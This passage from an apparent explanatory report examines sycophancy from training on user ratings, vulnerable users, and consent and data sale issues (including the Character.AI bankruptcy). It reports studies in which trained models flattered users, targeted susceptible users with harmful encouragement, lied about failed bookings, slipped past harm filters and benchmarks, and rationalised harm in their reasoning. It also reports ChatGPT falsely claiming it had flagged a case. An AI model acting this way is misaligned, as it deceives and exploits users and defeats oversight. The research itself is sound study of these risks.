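| Belief that they had been in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

In all three experiments, participants rated the flattering answers roughly 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and said they were about 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. A developer training the model on such ratings would therefore have taught it to give the answers that left people in real conflicts less willing to make amends.

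The effect on real conflicts is smaller but more relevant to a product. A fall of 10% is about half a point on the seven-point scale. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, the difference was larger. Half of those who had received flattering answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

Telling participants that an answer came from an AI made them trust it less but did not weaken its effect on their judgement. The flattery was hard to recognise. Stanford University (2026) describes a case in which a user had pretended to his or her girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model responded in academic language that the behaviour seemed to come from a sincere wish to understand the relationship, but never wrote that it was right. Extravagant praise for a silly business idea is easier to notice than a calm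 paragraph that takes the reader's side, which may help to explain why OpenAI's users noticed the April update so quickly while Cheng's participants noticed little.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because participants often read neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from dislike of criticism, and the results do not show how people would rate an answer that sets out both sides. All the participants were in the United States, and people elsewhere may expect different things from someone giving advice.

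### When people reasonably want support

A user who has decided to resign and wants help rehearsing the conversation does not need another list of reasons to stay. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others, and that deferring is often sensible. Patients reasonably treat doctors as authorities, and drivers lose nothing important by relying on GPS. Anthropic maintains that AI's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

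Shaoshuai Meng, a life scientist at Peking University, raised a related objection in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a July 2026 letter to *Science*. Meng agreed that training on user preference predictably produces sycophancy but questioned the comparison with strangers on the internet. Meng wrote that people flatter one another too, and that a less sycophantic model might seem less empathetic and lose users (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

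Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict because many users treat AI as a neutral source. They left open how an AI's answers would compare with a close friend's, who knows both parties and has to live with the consequences of bad advice.

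Their experiments partly ease the worry about empathy. A warm tone did not change how flattering answers affected people's judgement, so a developer can remove unearned endorsement without losing the warmth. But warmth did not significantly raise people's ratings of an answer's quality, so users may still rate a flattering answer above a kind but critical one.

What separates support from harm, then, is neither the tone nor the user's approval. Suppose a man has read his wife's private messages, found nothing, and asks a chatbot whether he was wrong. A supportive answer can acknowledge his anxiety and still explain why she is angry. A sycophantic one tells him that his suspicion justified the search. Four questions help to tell such answers apart:

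- **Does the answer leave out something he needs to know?** In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's view.
- **Does he know what kind of answer he is getting?** Someone who asks for a pep talk expects one. Participants who had asked for advice often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", and those who considered its advice more objective were more strongly affected by it.
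- **Would his wife get the opposite verdict?** *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites evidence that models endorse both sides of a moral conflict, depending on who describes it. A verdict that always favours the person asking contains no information about who is right.
- **Would he still approve of the answer after seeing its results?** Advice that suits his own values should survive this better than advice that merely relieved his guilt.

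A developer can check the first and third questions without ratings, by reading the answer for omissions and asking the model about the same conflict from the other side. The second requires asking users what they thought they were getting, and the fourth takes time.

### Approval now and interest later

Neither study followed people long enough to answer the fourth question. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the conversation and did not check later who apologised or which relationships recovered. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could detect regret only if the user expressed it in that conversation. The evidence that flattery wins approval is therefore stronger than the evidence about how it harms people over months.

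OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. It promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction but does not explain how the company would measure it. Counting how many users return is not enough, because version HH did well on daily returns and the participants in Cheng's experiments were more willing to return to the model that flattered them.

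Asking users for a second rating some weeks later would help in some cases. A woman whose carefully drafted message to her brother ended in a shouting match can revise her first rating. But if the chatbot persuaded her that she owed him no apology, and she never contacted him, she will not discover that an apology would have worked, and her second rating may be as favourable as her first. The same is true of users who adopt false beliefs and keep them. In these cases the developer needs a judge who can check the facts or consider the brother's side.

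Commercial pressure makes the gap harder to close. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold or that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. A memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The April rollback shows that customers can punish a company for flattery, but only when they notice it. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will reduce sycophancy and suggest that regulators require audits of models' behaviour before release.

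User ratings remain useful when agreement is unlikely to affect them. OpenAI still regards a thumbs-down as usually meaning that something went wrong, and a user who approves of working code has often just run it. A thumbs-up for personal advice, a moral verdict or a disputed belief is much weaker evidence of a good answer. Developers should give it little weight in training unless another judge has confirmed that the answer is sound, especially because a model could learn to flatter only the users who reward it.

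## Protecting vulnerable and isolated users

A model that flatters only the users who reward it will do the most damage to people who find it hard to notice the flattery. Many of them are vulnerable users, whom the system is more likely to harm because of their condition or circumstances (a crisis, illness, isolation, dependence or youth).

Collecting feedback can hurt vulnerable and isolated users in two ways. Training on their ratings may teach the model to exploit them. The collection process can also hurt them directly, whatever the model learns. A developer may try an untested version on someone who is suicidal, ask for a rating at a terrible moment, or store an intimate confession because the user clicked a button underneath it. These two harms need different remedies, since discarding a suicidal user's rating keeps it out of training but doesn't help the user if they have already read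 a dangerous answer.

### Training on people who reward bad answers

The clearest evidence that training can produce an exploitative model comes from simulations that Williams and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four settings, and other AI models played the users and rated the answers.

| Setting | What the simulated user wants | What the model learned to do |
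|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit or impulse, such as gambling, drinking or theft | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | A ticket, room or table, when the booking tool has failed | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on an action | To know whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
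| Politics | A view on a political question | Agree strongly with the user's side, however extreme |

The model in training was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. In each round it responded to 160 situations, and the simulated users scored the conversations from 1 to 10. The ten highest-scoring conversations counted as thumbs-up and the ten lowest as thumbs-down. The model was then trained with KTO on those 20 conversations, and the next round began with the new version.

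The model learned to give harmful answers within a few rounds. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem considered selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the stock count so that nobody would notice.

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. That is plausible for bookings, because customers cannot see that the tool has failed, but not for therapy, where many people value an honest answer. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mix of users, only some of whom were susceptible, meaning that a harmful answer could win their approval. The model could read notes that described susceptible users as easily led or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned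 to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

### Why a small minority is enough

Some invented scores show why training favours this behaviour. Suppose users rate answers from 0 to 1, as follows:

| Users | Score for an honest answer | Score for a flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (98%) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Susceptible (2%) | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The model's average score depends on whom it flatters:

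- Honest answers for everyone earn 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.788.
- Flattery for everyone earns 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.312.
- Honest answers for ordinary users and flattery for susceptible ones earn 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802.

Targeting susceptible users raises the average by 0.014, which is the 0.7 gained on each of them multiplied by their 2% share of users. If they made up 0.1% of users, the gain would be 0.0007, and it would stay positive however small the group was. A smaller group provides fewer training examples, so the model may take longer to learn to target it. A developer who watched only the average would see it rise by less than 2% and would probably consider that an improvement.

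To target people, the model has to tell them apart. Let q be the probability that a user who shows some cue is susceptible. Flattering that user pays when

0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) > 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q)

which holds when q is above 5/12, or about 42%. With only 2% of users susceptible to begin with, the cue has to be more than 35 times as common among them as among the rest. Few single remarks are that revealing. A long conversation, or a memory of earlier ones, contains many remarks that a model can combine.

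Williams and colleagues tested several cues in the therapy setting, this time with half the users susceptible. In one version, the notes described susceptible users as liking red and the others as liking blue, without mentioning gullibility. The model learned to exploit the susceptible users faster than when the notes called them gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful. In another version, all users began with identical messages, so the model could identify susceptible users only by talking to them. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

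Deleting words such as "depressed" or "lonely" from a user's profile is weak protection, because the model can learn during training to rely on other details that correlate with the same ratings. Paid raters are harder to target individually, since the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer, but it can still learn tricks that work on raters in general.

### Tests and filters that missed the problem

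Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on standard measures of sycophancy and toxic language. The sycophancy tests check, for instance, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, or praises a poem more when the user claims to have written it. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores were indistinguishable from the original's. The quiz questions don't involve a user asking permission to gamble, so they never trigger the behavior the model has learned.

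A better check uses conversations like those in training. The developer sends the same message twice, changing one detail about the user, and compares the answers. The researchers did this by hand for illustration, with two patients who differed only in their character notes. The method works only for cues that somebody thinks to try, and few testers would have thought of favourite colours.

Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. The examples did improve scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

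The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried filtering with a general instruction, a written constitution, and a five-point harm scale, and they tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was reliably best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage customers from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter let these answers through even though its input showed that the booking tool had failed and its instructions stated that hiding the failure was deceptive.

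In therapy and politics, the filter caught most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that passed. A filter is worth having, but developers should check the trained model's behaviour as well as what the filter removed.

Reading the model's reasoning did not help much either. When asked to write out its thoughts before answering, a model trained with 10% susceptible users nearly always justified harmful answers as being for the user's own good, so a reviewer looking for stated ill will would rarely have found it.

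### Later simulations

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) later found related effects, also with simulated users, in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They reused three of the four settings, leaving out bookings, and trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Half the users were susceptible. The researchers measured how much more harmful a model's answers were for susceptible users than for the others.

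Larger models exploited susceptible users less in therapy talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 between model size and the harm gap) but more in the other two settings, advice (0.81) and politics (0.72). To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy. They told the model that it was a therapist, then told it which users were vulnerable, and finally removed the differences in writing style between the two groups. The results came close to those in therapy talk only after the last change. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning that a user is fragile, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting a validation-seeking tone.

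Safety training can protect users in some conditions, which complicates the earlier finding about safety data. When the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models that had never had safety training, both became about as exploitative in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harmful exploitation. The training method is one likely reason. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) here compared five answers to the same message, so a model that almost never writes a harmful answer would seldom have one to reinforce. By contrast, the KTO procedure picked the ten highest-scoring conversations out of 160, so a rare harmful answer could enter training if it scored well.

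Eshuijs and colleagues found that most of the seven safety benchmarks they examined were poor predictors of which models would go wrong. A sycophancy benchmark predicted the results well for advice but not for therapy. The models' answers before training were no better as predictors, since some models that began with no harm gap ended with a large one.

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), Hu, Wang and colleagues found that a model that trained itself on conversations with simulated users became less honest when 10% of those users were biased. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that training models to please simulated audiences, in tasks such as selling products, slightly improved performance but sharply increased deception. Both results fit the same pattern, but neither study repeated the original experiment.

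All this evidence depends on AI models that imitate people. Eshuijs and colleagues found low agreement between their simulated ratings and those of a second AI model. Williams and colleagues explain that an experiment with real users would have been very costly and might have been unethical, because it would mean repeatedly giving people a model that was learning to harm them. They argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward bad answers. That minority very probably exists, but nobody can infer from the simulations how quickly a commercial chatbot would learn to identify those users, or whether its other training would prevent this.

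### How many users are at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of serious distress in a given week. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, so the small percentages in OpenAI's estimates represent large numbers of people.

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million |
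|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row, so the total is between 0.15% and 0.37%. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially, because small differences in method have a large effect when events are this rare. The estimates are based on signs in conversations, not on diagnoses.

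Sharma and colleagues found that about one in 300 Claude conversations from a week in December 2025 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Conversations with more vulnerable users were also more likely to carry a risk of distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions. Comparing the one-in-300 figure with OpenAI's would not show which company has more troubled users, because it counts conversations instead of people, one person can have many conversations, and the definitions differ.

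Being in crisis is also different from being susceptible in the sense used in the simulations. A man in despair may give a thumbs-down to an answer that encourages him to drink, while a gambler who shows no sign of crisis may give a thumbs-up to one that says his luck is about to turn. A developer who protects only people in crisis will leave users like the gambler unprotected.

Isolation is even harder to see in a transcript. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied it in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Participants filled in standard questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional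 dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier, socialized less with other people, and showed more dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The voice versions seemed better than text at first, but the advantage faded with heavy use. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness and less dependence than freely chosen ones. Participants who trusted the chatbot more also tended to become more dependent on it.

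The study does not show that heavy use made people lonely. Fang and colleagues randomised the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The study also had no group without a chatbot. The average participant spent only about five minutes a day talking to the chatbot, 72% had never used a companion chatbot, and few showed much dependence at the start, so the results may not apply to someone who talks to a chatbot all night.

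The link still matters for anyone collecting ratings, because people who talk more have more replies to rate. If a developer weights every rating equally, the loneliest users may have the most influence over how the model treats everyone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety researchers responded to the study by proposing that the company nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company did not act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe harm to some users.

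### Finding people in crisis

Most protections begin by identifying who needs them. Suppose a product has 1,000,000 weekly users and 700 of them are in crisis, which matches OpenAI's figure of 0.07%. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of the people in crisis (its sensitivity) and does not flag 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

| | In crisis | Not in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 9,993 |
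| Not flagged | 70 | 989,307 |

Only 630 of the 10,623 people flagged, or about 6%, are in crisis. The detector is fairly accurate, but it wrongly flags 1% of the very large group who are not. Specificity would have to rise to about 99.94% for half of the flags to be correct without missing more people in crisis. OpenAI compares this to testing for rare diseases and accepts some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

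Running a second detector of the same quality on the 10,623 flagged users could remove most of the false alarms, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. It would keep the flags on 567 people in crisis and about 100 others, so 85% of the remaining flags would be right. But the number of people in crisis who were missed would rise from 70 to 133. In practice the two detectors are likely to make the same mistakes. Both could wrongly flag a novelist drafting a suicide note for a character and miss a man who hides his despair behind jokes.

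The number of false alarms a developer should tolerate depends on what happens when a user is flagged. Leaving a person's ratings out of training does that person very little harm, so the detector can be set to flag many people. With 99% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it would miss only seven people in crisis but would discard ratings from almost 100,000 others. The same setting would be a poor choice for deciding whose conversations an employee should read.

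Real detectors also fail in ways that a single accuracy figure doesn't show. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that the company's classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block content they should have blocked. Its safeguards also became less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide but give an unsafe answer many messages later. Two months later, OpenAI reported over 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations. Developers should test their detectors on long conversations, since isolated users may have many of them.

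Checking a chatbot's answers can be easier than diagnosing the user. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed more than a million words between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, whom the chatbot had persuaded that the fate of the world was in his hands. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him. A developer can exclude such conversations from the positive training examples without deciding whether the user is ill. However, the booking simulation showed that checking answers is least effective when the manipulation is subtle.

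### Preventing harm from the collection itself

An A/B test of a new version on a large product will include people in danger. If the test covers 1% of 800 million users, OpenAI's estimate implies that about 12,000 of those 8 million people will show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent during the week. None of them chose to take part in a test, so the developer should first run its safety tests on prepared conversations and should not give the public any version that fails.

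Screening beforehand cannot exclude users who fall into crisis after the test begins, so the product also needs a way to move a conversation back to an established model when signs of crisis appear. OpenAI already reroutes sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. With this safeguard in place, however, good results in the live test are not evidence that the new version is safe for people in crisis, because the established model handled their conversations once signs of crisis appeared.

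The developer should also stop asking for ratings when a conversation turns to suicide, abuse or a break with reality, and for some time afterwards. With a side-by-side choice, a woman who has just described wanting to die would be asked to read two answers and pick her favourite, and one of them may be worse than anything she would otherwise have seen. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and a way to report a problem can stay, because users decide whether to use them.

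The developer stores each rating with its conversation, so one click can put an account of an affair, an overdose or a psychotic episode in a dataset that people will read. The developer can instead keep the rating and delete the text, or have an AI model summarise patterns across many conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did to avoid reading raw chats. The crisis flag is also sensitive. In the example above, 9,993 people would have records falsely suggesting that they were in crisis. If the flag is used only to exclude a rating, the developer should delete it afterwards.

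### Comparing the options

| Option | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the ratings of flagged users | Training on approval from the people the detector finds | People it misses, and a model that learns nothing from those it finds |
| Delay the ratings | Training on approval given at the height of a crisis | Users who never come back or go on believing a falsehood |
| Cap each person's weight | A few heavy users dominating the data | The incentive to exploit a minority |
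| Run supervised studies with ethics review | Exposing people without their knowledge or anyone watching | High cost and small samples |

In the example with invented scores, excluding 90% of the susceptible users would reduce their share of the ratings from 2% to about 0.2%, and the reward for targeting them would fall from 0.014 to about 0.0014. The exclusion would cost almost nothing to run, but this estimate assumes a detector that can recognise susceptibility. A detector built to find people in crisis would do less well.

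Delaying ratings helps only if users discover the mistake before they rate, so the length of the delay matters. According to Adler, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks's delusions for nearly a month before he realised what had happened, so if the developer had asked for his second opinion after a week, he would still have believed them.

A cap on each user's ratings limits the influence of people who rate often. Suppose the 2% of users who are susceptible give ten ratings each and everyone else gives one. The susceptible users then supply 17% of the ratings, and the reward for exploiting them rises from 0.014 to about 0.12. Counting each person once lowers the reward to 0.014 again but doesn't eliminate it. A cap is still worth having because it requires no detector and no private information beyond an account number. It also limits the damage from malicious ratings like those Hilel and colleagues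 studied.

Supervised studies show what happens to people over time, which ratings cannot do. An institutional review board, a committee that examines the ethics of research on people, approved the study by Fang and colleagues. The researchers knew which version each participant had, and they measured loneliness directly instead of inferring it from clicks. A study that recruited more vulnerable people would also need staff on call and clear rules for withdrawing anyone who was getting worse. Even then, it could not supply as many ratings as training requires, and many people in acute crisis could not reasonably be asked to take part.

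A sensible default combines these measures. Capping each user's weight is easy enough for any product. Developers should exclude flagged users' approval on personal matters from training, and for this purpose should set the detector to flag users even when it is unsure. Delayed ratings from a sample of ordinary users are a useful check. Before releasing a companion chatbot or a feature that encourages long emotional conversations, a company should also run a supervised study, because loneliness and dependence may develop too slowly to show in a launch test.

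### The people whom exclusion silences

Exclusion has a serious drawback. People who have been through a crisis know things about a chatbot's answers that no one else does, and without their ratings, the model learns how to talk to them from people who have never been in their position. The detector's errors make this worse. The 9,993 people it wrongly flags are unlikely to be a random sample. They will probably include many who are grieving, have a long-term illness, or hold unusual religious beliefs, and the model will learn less from all of them.

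After Brooks recovered, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, and it replied falsely that it had flagged the case for human review. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the severe psychological impact. Adler reports that the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. After Brooks objected, another message encouraged him to give problematic answers a thumbs-down. If OpenAI had also excluded ratings from users in distress, any thumbs-down he gave would have had no effect.

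Discarding flagged users' thumbs-up but keeping their thumbs-down in training would backfire. In the invented example, susceptible users gave honest answers a score of only 0.2, so many of their thumbs-down would be for good advice they did not want to hear. The model would learn not to give them that advice.

The developer can instead treat a complaint as a report to investigate. A trained reviewer reads the conversation, with the user's permission, and decides which answer was at fault. The corrected example can then go into training even though the rating does not. Clinicians' judgements and simulated patients can supply similar examples, and people who have recovered from a crisis can help write the reviewers' rules, for pay and at a time of their choosing. This takes staff, and Adler accepts that OpenAI receives an enormous volume of messages and that many support workers are not equipped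 to help people in crisis. But Brooks had offered the company his full transcripts. A reviewer could have used them to trace how the delusion grew from one answer to the next, which is impossible with only a thumbs-down on a single reply.

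## Getting consent to train on conversations

When Allan Brooks offered OpenAI his transcripts, he knew what was in them and why he wanted someone to read them. Most conversations instead reach a training set because a setting allowed it, and many users have never looked at that setting.

Valid consent to training has four conditions:

- The user knows that the company will train on the conversation, who may read it, how long the company will keep it, and who could acquire it later.
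- The user has a real choice. They can refuse without losing the product, and they have to do something to agree.
- The user is able to decide. Young children are not, and an adult in acute crisis may not be for a time.
- The user can withdraw, and withdrawing has an effect.

### Defaults, opt-outs and rated chats

Most large consumer chatbots train on conversations unless the user turns a setting off. Suppose 1,000 people use such a product and 50 turn training off. The other 950 include people who are happy to help, people who do not care and people who never found the setting, and the company cannot tell them apart. If training had been off at the start and 100 people had turned it on, the company would at least know that those 100 had agreed to it.

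Asking for consent first reduces the data available for training, though a large product can still collect plenty. At Cider Chat's rate of about 0.6% of turns, a product with 10 million replies a week would collect 60,000 ratings. If one user in ten agreed to training, and those users rated as often as everyone else, the developer would still get 6,000 a week, or about 300,000 a year. That is three times the number at which Han and colleagues found single labels almost as useful as pairs. The loss would matter much more for a small product. People who agree may also differ from people who refuse, for instance by having less to hide, and weighting by topic won't fully correct for that.

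A rating can override a user's earlier decision to opt out of training. OpenAI explains on its help pages that if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, it may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic makes a similar exception in its privacy policy for material that users report through its feedback buttons.

The companies can fairly answer that rating is optional and that a rating is useless for training without its conversation. But a woman who clicks thumbs-down because a recipe was too salty probably does not mean to share what she wrote about her miscarriage eight messages earlier. Frik and colleagues' participants disagreed about what a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to, and such users are unlikely to guess that a click also covers everything they have typed.

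When a user rates a response, the developer can ask whether to send only the rating, the rated exchange or the whole conversation. For users who have opted out of training, the default should be to send only the rating. Even without the text, a developer who sees thumbs-down ratings rise after an update knows to investigate.

### What four companies' terms allow

The table compares the consumer terms that four companies published in 2025. The companies revise these terms often, so the current versions may differ. Business customers usually get stricter terms.

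| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) | Meta (Meta AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training default for adults | On, with a setting to turn it off | The user chooses, with the switch preset to on | On, with a setting to turn it off | On, with no general off switch; an objection form in the EU |
| How long the company keeps chats | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days | Up to five years with training on; 30 days with it off | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to 72 hours with the setting off | No single fixed period |
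| Rated chats | May train on the whole conversation despite an opt-out | May train on them despite an opt-out; keeps them up to five years | Keeps chats for up to 72 hours even with the setting off, partly to process feedback | Has trained on users' reactions, as in the Love experiment |
| Human review | Staff and contractors may read chats for safety, support and improvement | Staff may read chats that users send as feedback or that safety systems flag | Trained reviewers read a sample, which Google keeps for up to three years | Terms allow manual as well as automated review |
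| Minors | From age 13; parents can turn off training on a linked teenager's account | Adults only | Setting off by default for under-18s | Teenagers may use it; Meta excluded under-18s' public posts from training in the EU |

Before Anthropic adopted its terms in August 2025, it generally did not train on consumers' chats unless the user sent feedback or a safety system flagged the conversation. It asked existing users to choose in a pop-up that had a prominent accept button and a smaller switch for training, which was on by default. Asking everyone is better than changing the policy silently, but a user who clicked the button without reading agreed to five years of storage.

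*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of six American developers, including all four in the table. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, some kept the data indefinitely, and four appeared to include children's chats. The study relied on what the companies disclosed, so it does not show what they do internally.

Any request for consent should mention human review separately, because a user who allows a company to "improve the model" may assume that only a computer will read the chat. Google does warn people not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see, but that is hard to avoid for someone who opened the chatbot to discuss a confidential problem.

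### What the law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent, so a company cannot obtain it through a training setting that is on by default.

Training on conversations without consent may still be lawful, because consent is only one of six legal bases for using personal data under EU law. Companies that train by default usually rely on another, called legitimate interests. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued an opinion on how this basis applies to AI models. The company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, must need the personal data to pursue it, and must show that people's rights do not outweigh it. The last step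 depends partly on what users reasonably expect. They may expect a company to learn from a request to fix a spreadsheet, but probably not from a description of a rape given to a character posing as a therapist. Users can also object to this kind of processing, which is the legal reason for many opt-outs.

The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless a specific exception applies. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but legitimate interests is not. In 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive data, such as health data, together with ordinary data and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive. A developer training on millions of European chats will have some about antidepressants or pregnancies, so it needs either a reliable way to remove them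 or explicit consent from the people concerned.

The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind, but companies do need a parent's verified consent to collect personal information online from children under 13. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) updated its rule in 2025, it said that disclosing a child's data to another company to train AI requires separate consent from the parent. Some states protect teenagers too. According to the Texas Attorney General, digital services in Texas may not share or sell any minor's identifying information without permission from a parent or guardian. Washington State's health data law requires companies to get consent before collecting more health data than the service needs, and a signed authorisation before selling any health data.

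A December 2025 draft from the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed a stricter rule for AI services that imitate human companions. Providers would have needed separate consent to train on users' conversations or sensitive information, meaning agreement to that one use rather than to the terms as a whole. The final rules, which companies must follow instead of the draft, took effect on 15 July 2026.

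### The Character.AI sale

None of the settings in the table covers what happens to users' chats if the company fails. Character Technologies, which owns Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It offered to sell the app, its models and its users' conversations. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*.

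The chats came from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). They included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with characters posing as therapists and doctors. The company linked each chat to the user's profile and IP address, and gave risk scores to users it flagged. Forty-two attorneys general objected that under the proposed terms the buyer would not have to honour deletion requests and could resell the data.

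Users could hardly have known that this might happen. Character.AI's privacy policy allowed it to disclose information in a sale of company assets, but the company told users in another notice that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Crowell & Moring, *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). One of its chatbots went further and told a user that it would share nothing "unless you give the okay" (Smalley, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, 2026). The company had also updated its privacy policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer.

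These facts come from a filing by the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies. At the Trustee's request, the court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser who reports on what users would lose in a sale and how to limit that loss. The Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson on 18 November.

Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder in its sale when the LLC had existed for one day. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the signed contract made the deal depend on a court order that would let the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties." *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (Exame, 2026) reports that Character.AI gave assurances in the contract that it had the necessary permissions, including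 from parents, and that these allowed the buyer to keep using the data for the same purposes. The contract also excluded data that Character.AI was legally required to erase before the sale. But according to Rijo, the assurances lapse when the sale closes, and the buyer made no privacy commitments for afterwards.

People disagree about whether the old promises would still protect users. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Smalley that the earlier policy would bind a buyer, who could change it only with users' consent. The attorneys general read the proposed terms as letting the buyer ignore that policy. A court order could settle the dispute by writing the duties into the terms of the sale.

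According to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Judge Brendan Shannon accepted Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on 24 November on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it, and the company named Octave, an investment firm. Smirks and Pangs then won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash and the rest other benefits. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, Character.AI denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said that user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts and chat histories, but that no accounts of users under 18, or their associated data, would transfer.

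That exclusion meets one of the states' main demands, but its effect depends on how the company identifies minors. According to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), the 2.1 million figure counts accounts with a declared age under 18. If the company relies on the same declarations, the buyer will still receive the chats of a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20.

On 3 December the states and the ombudsman asked for a seven-day delay to the sale hearing (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). The hearing had been due on 7 and 8 December. As of 4 December, the judge had not yet approved the sale.

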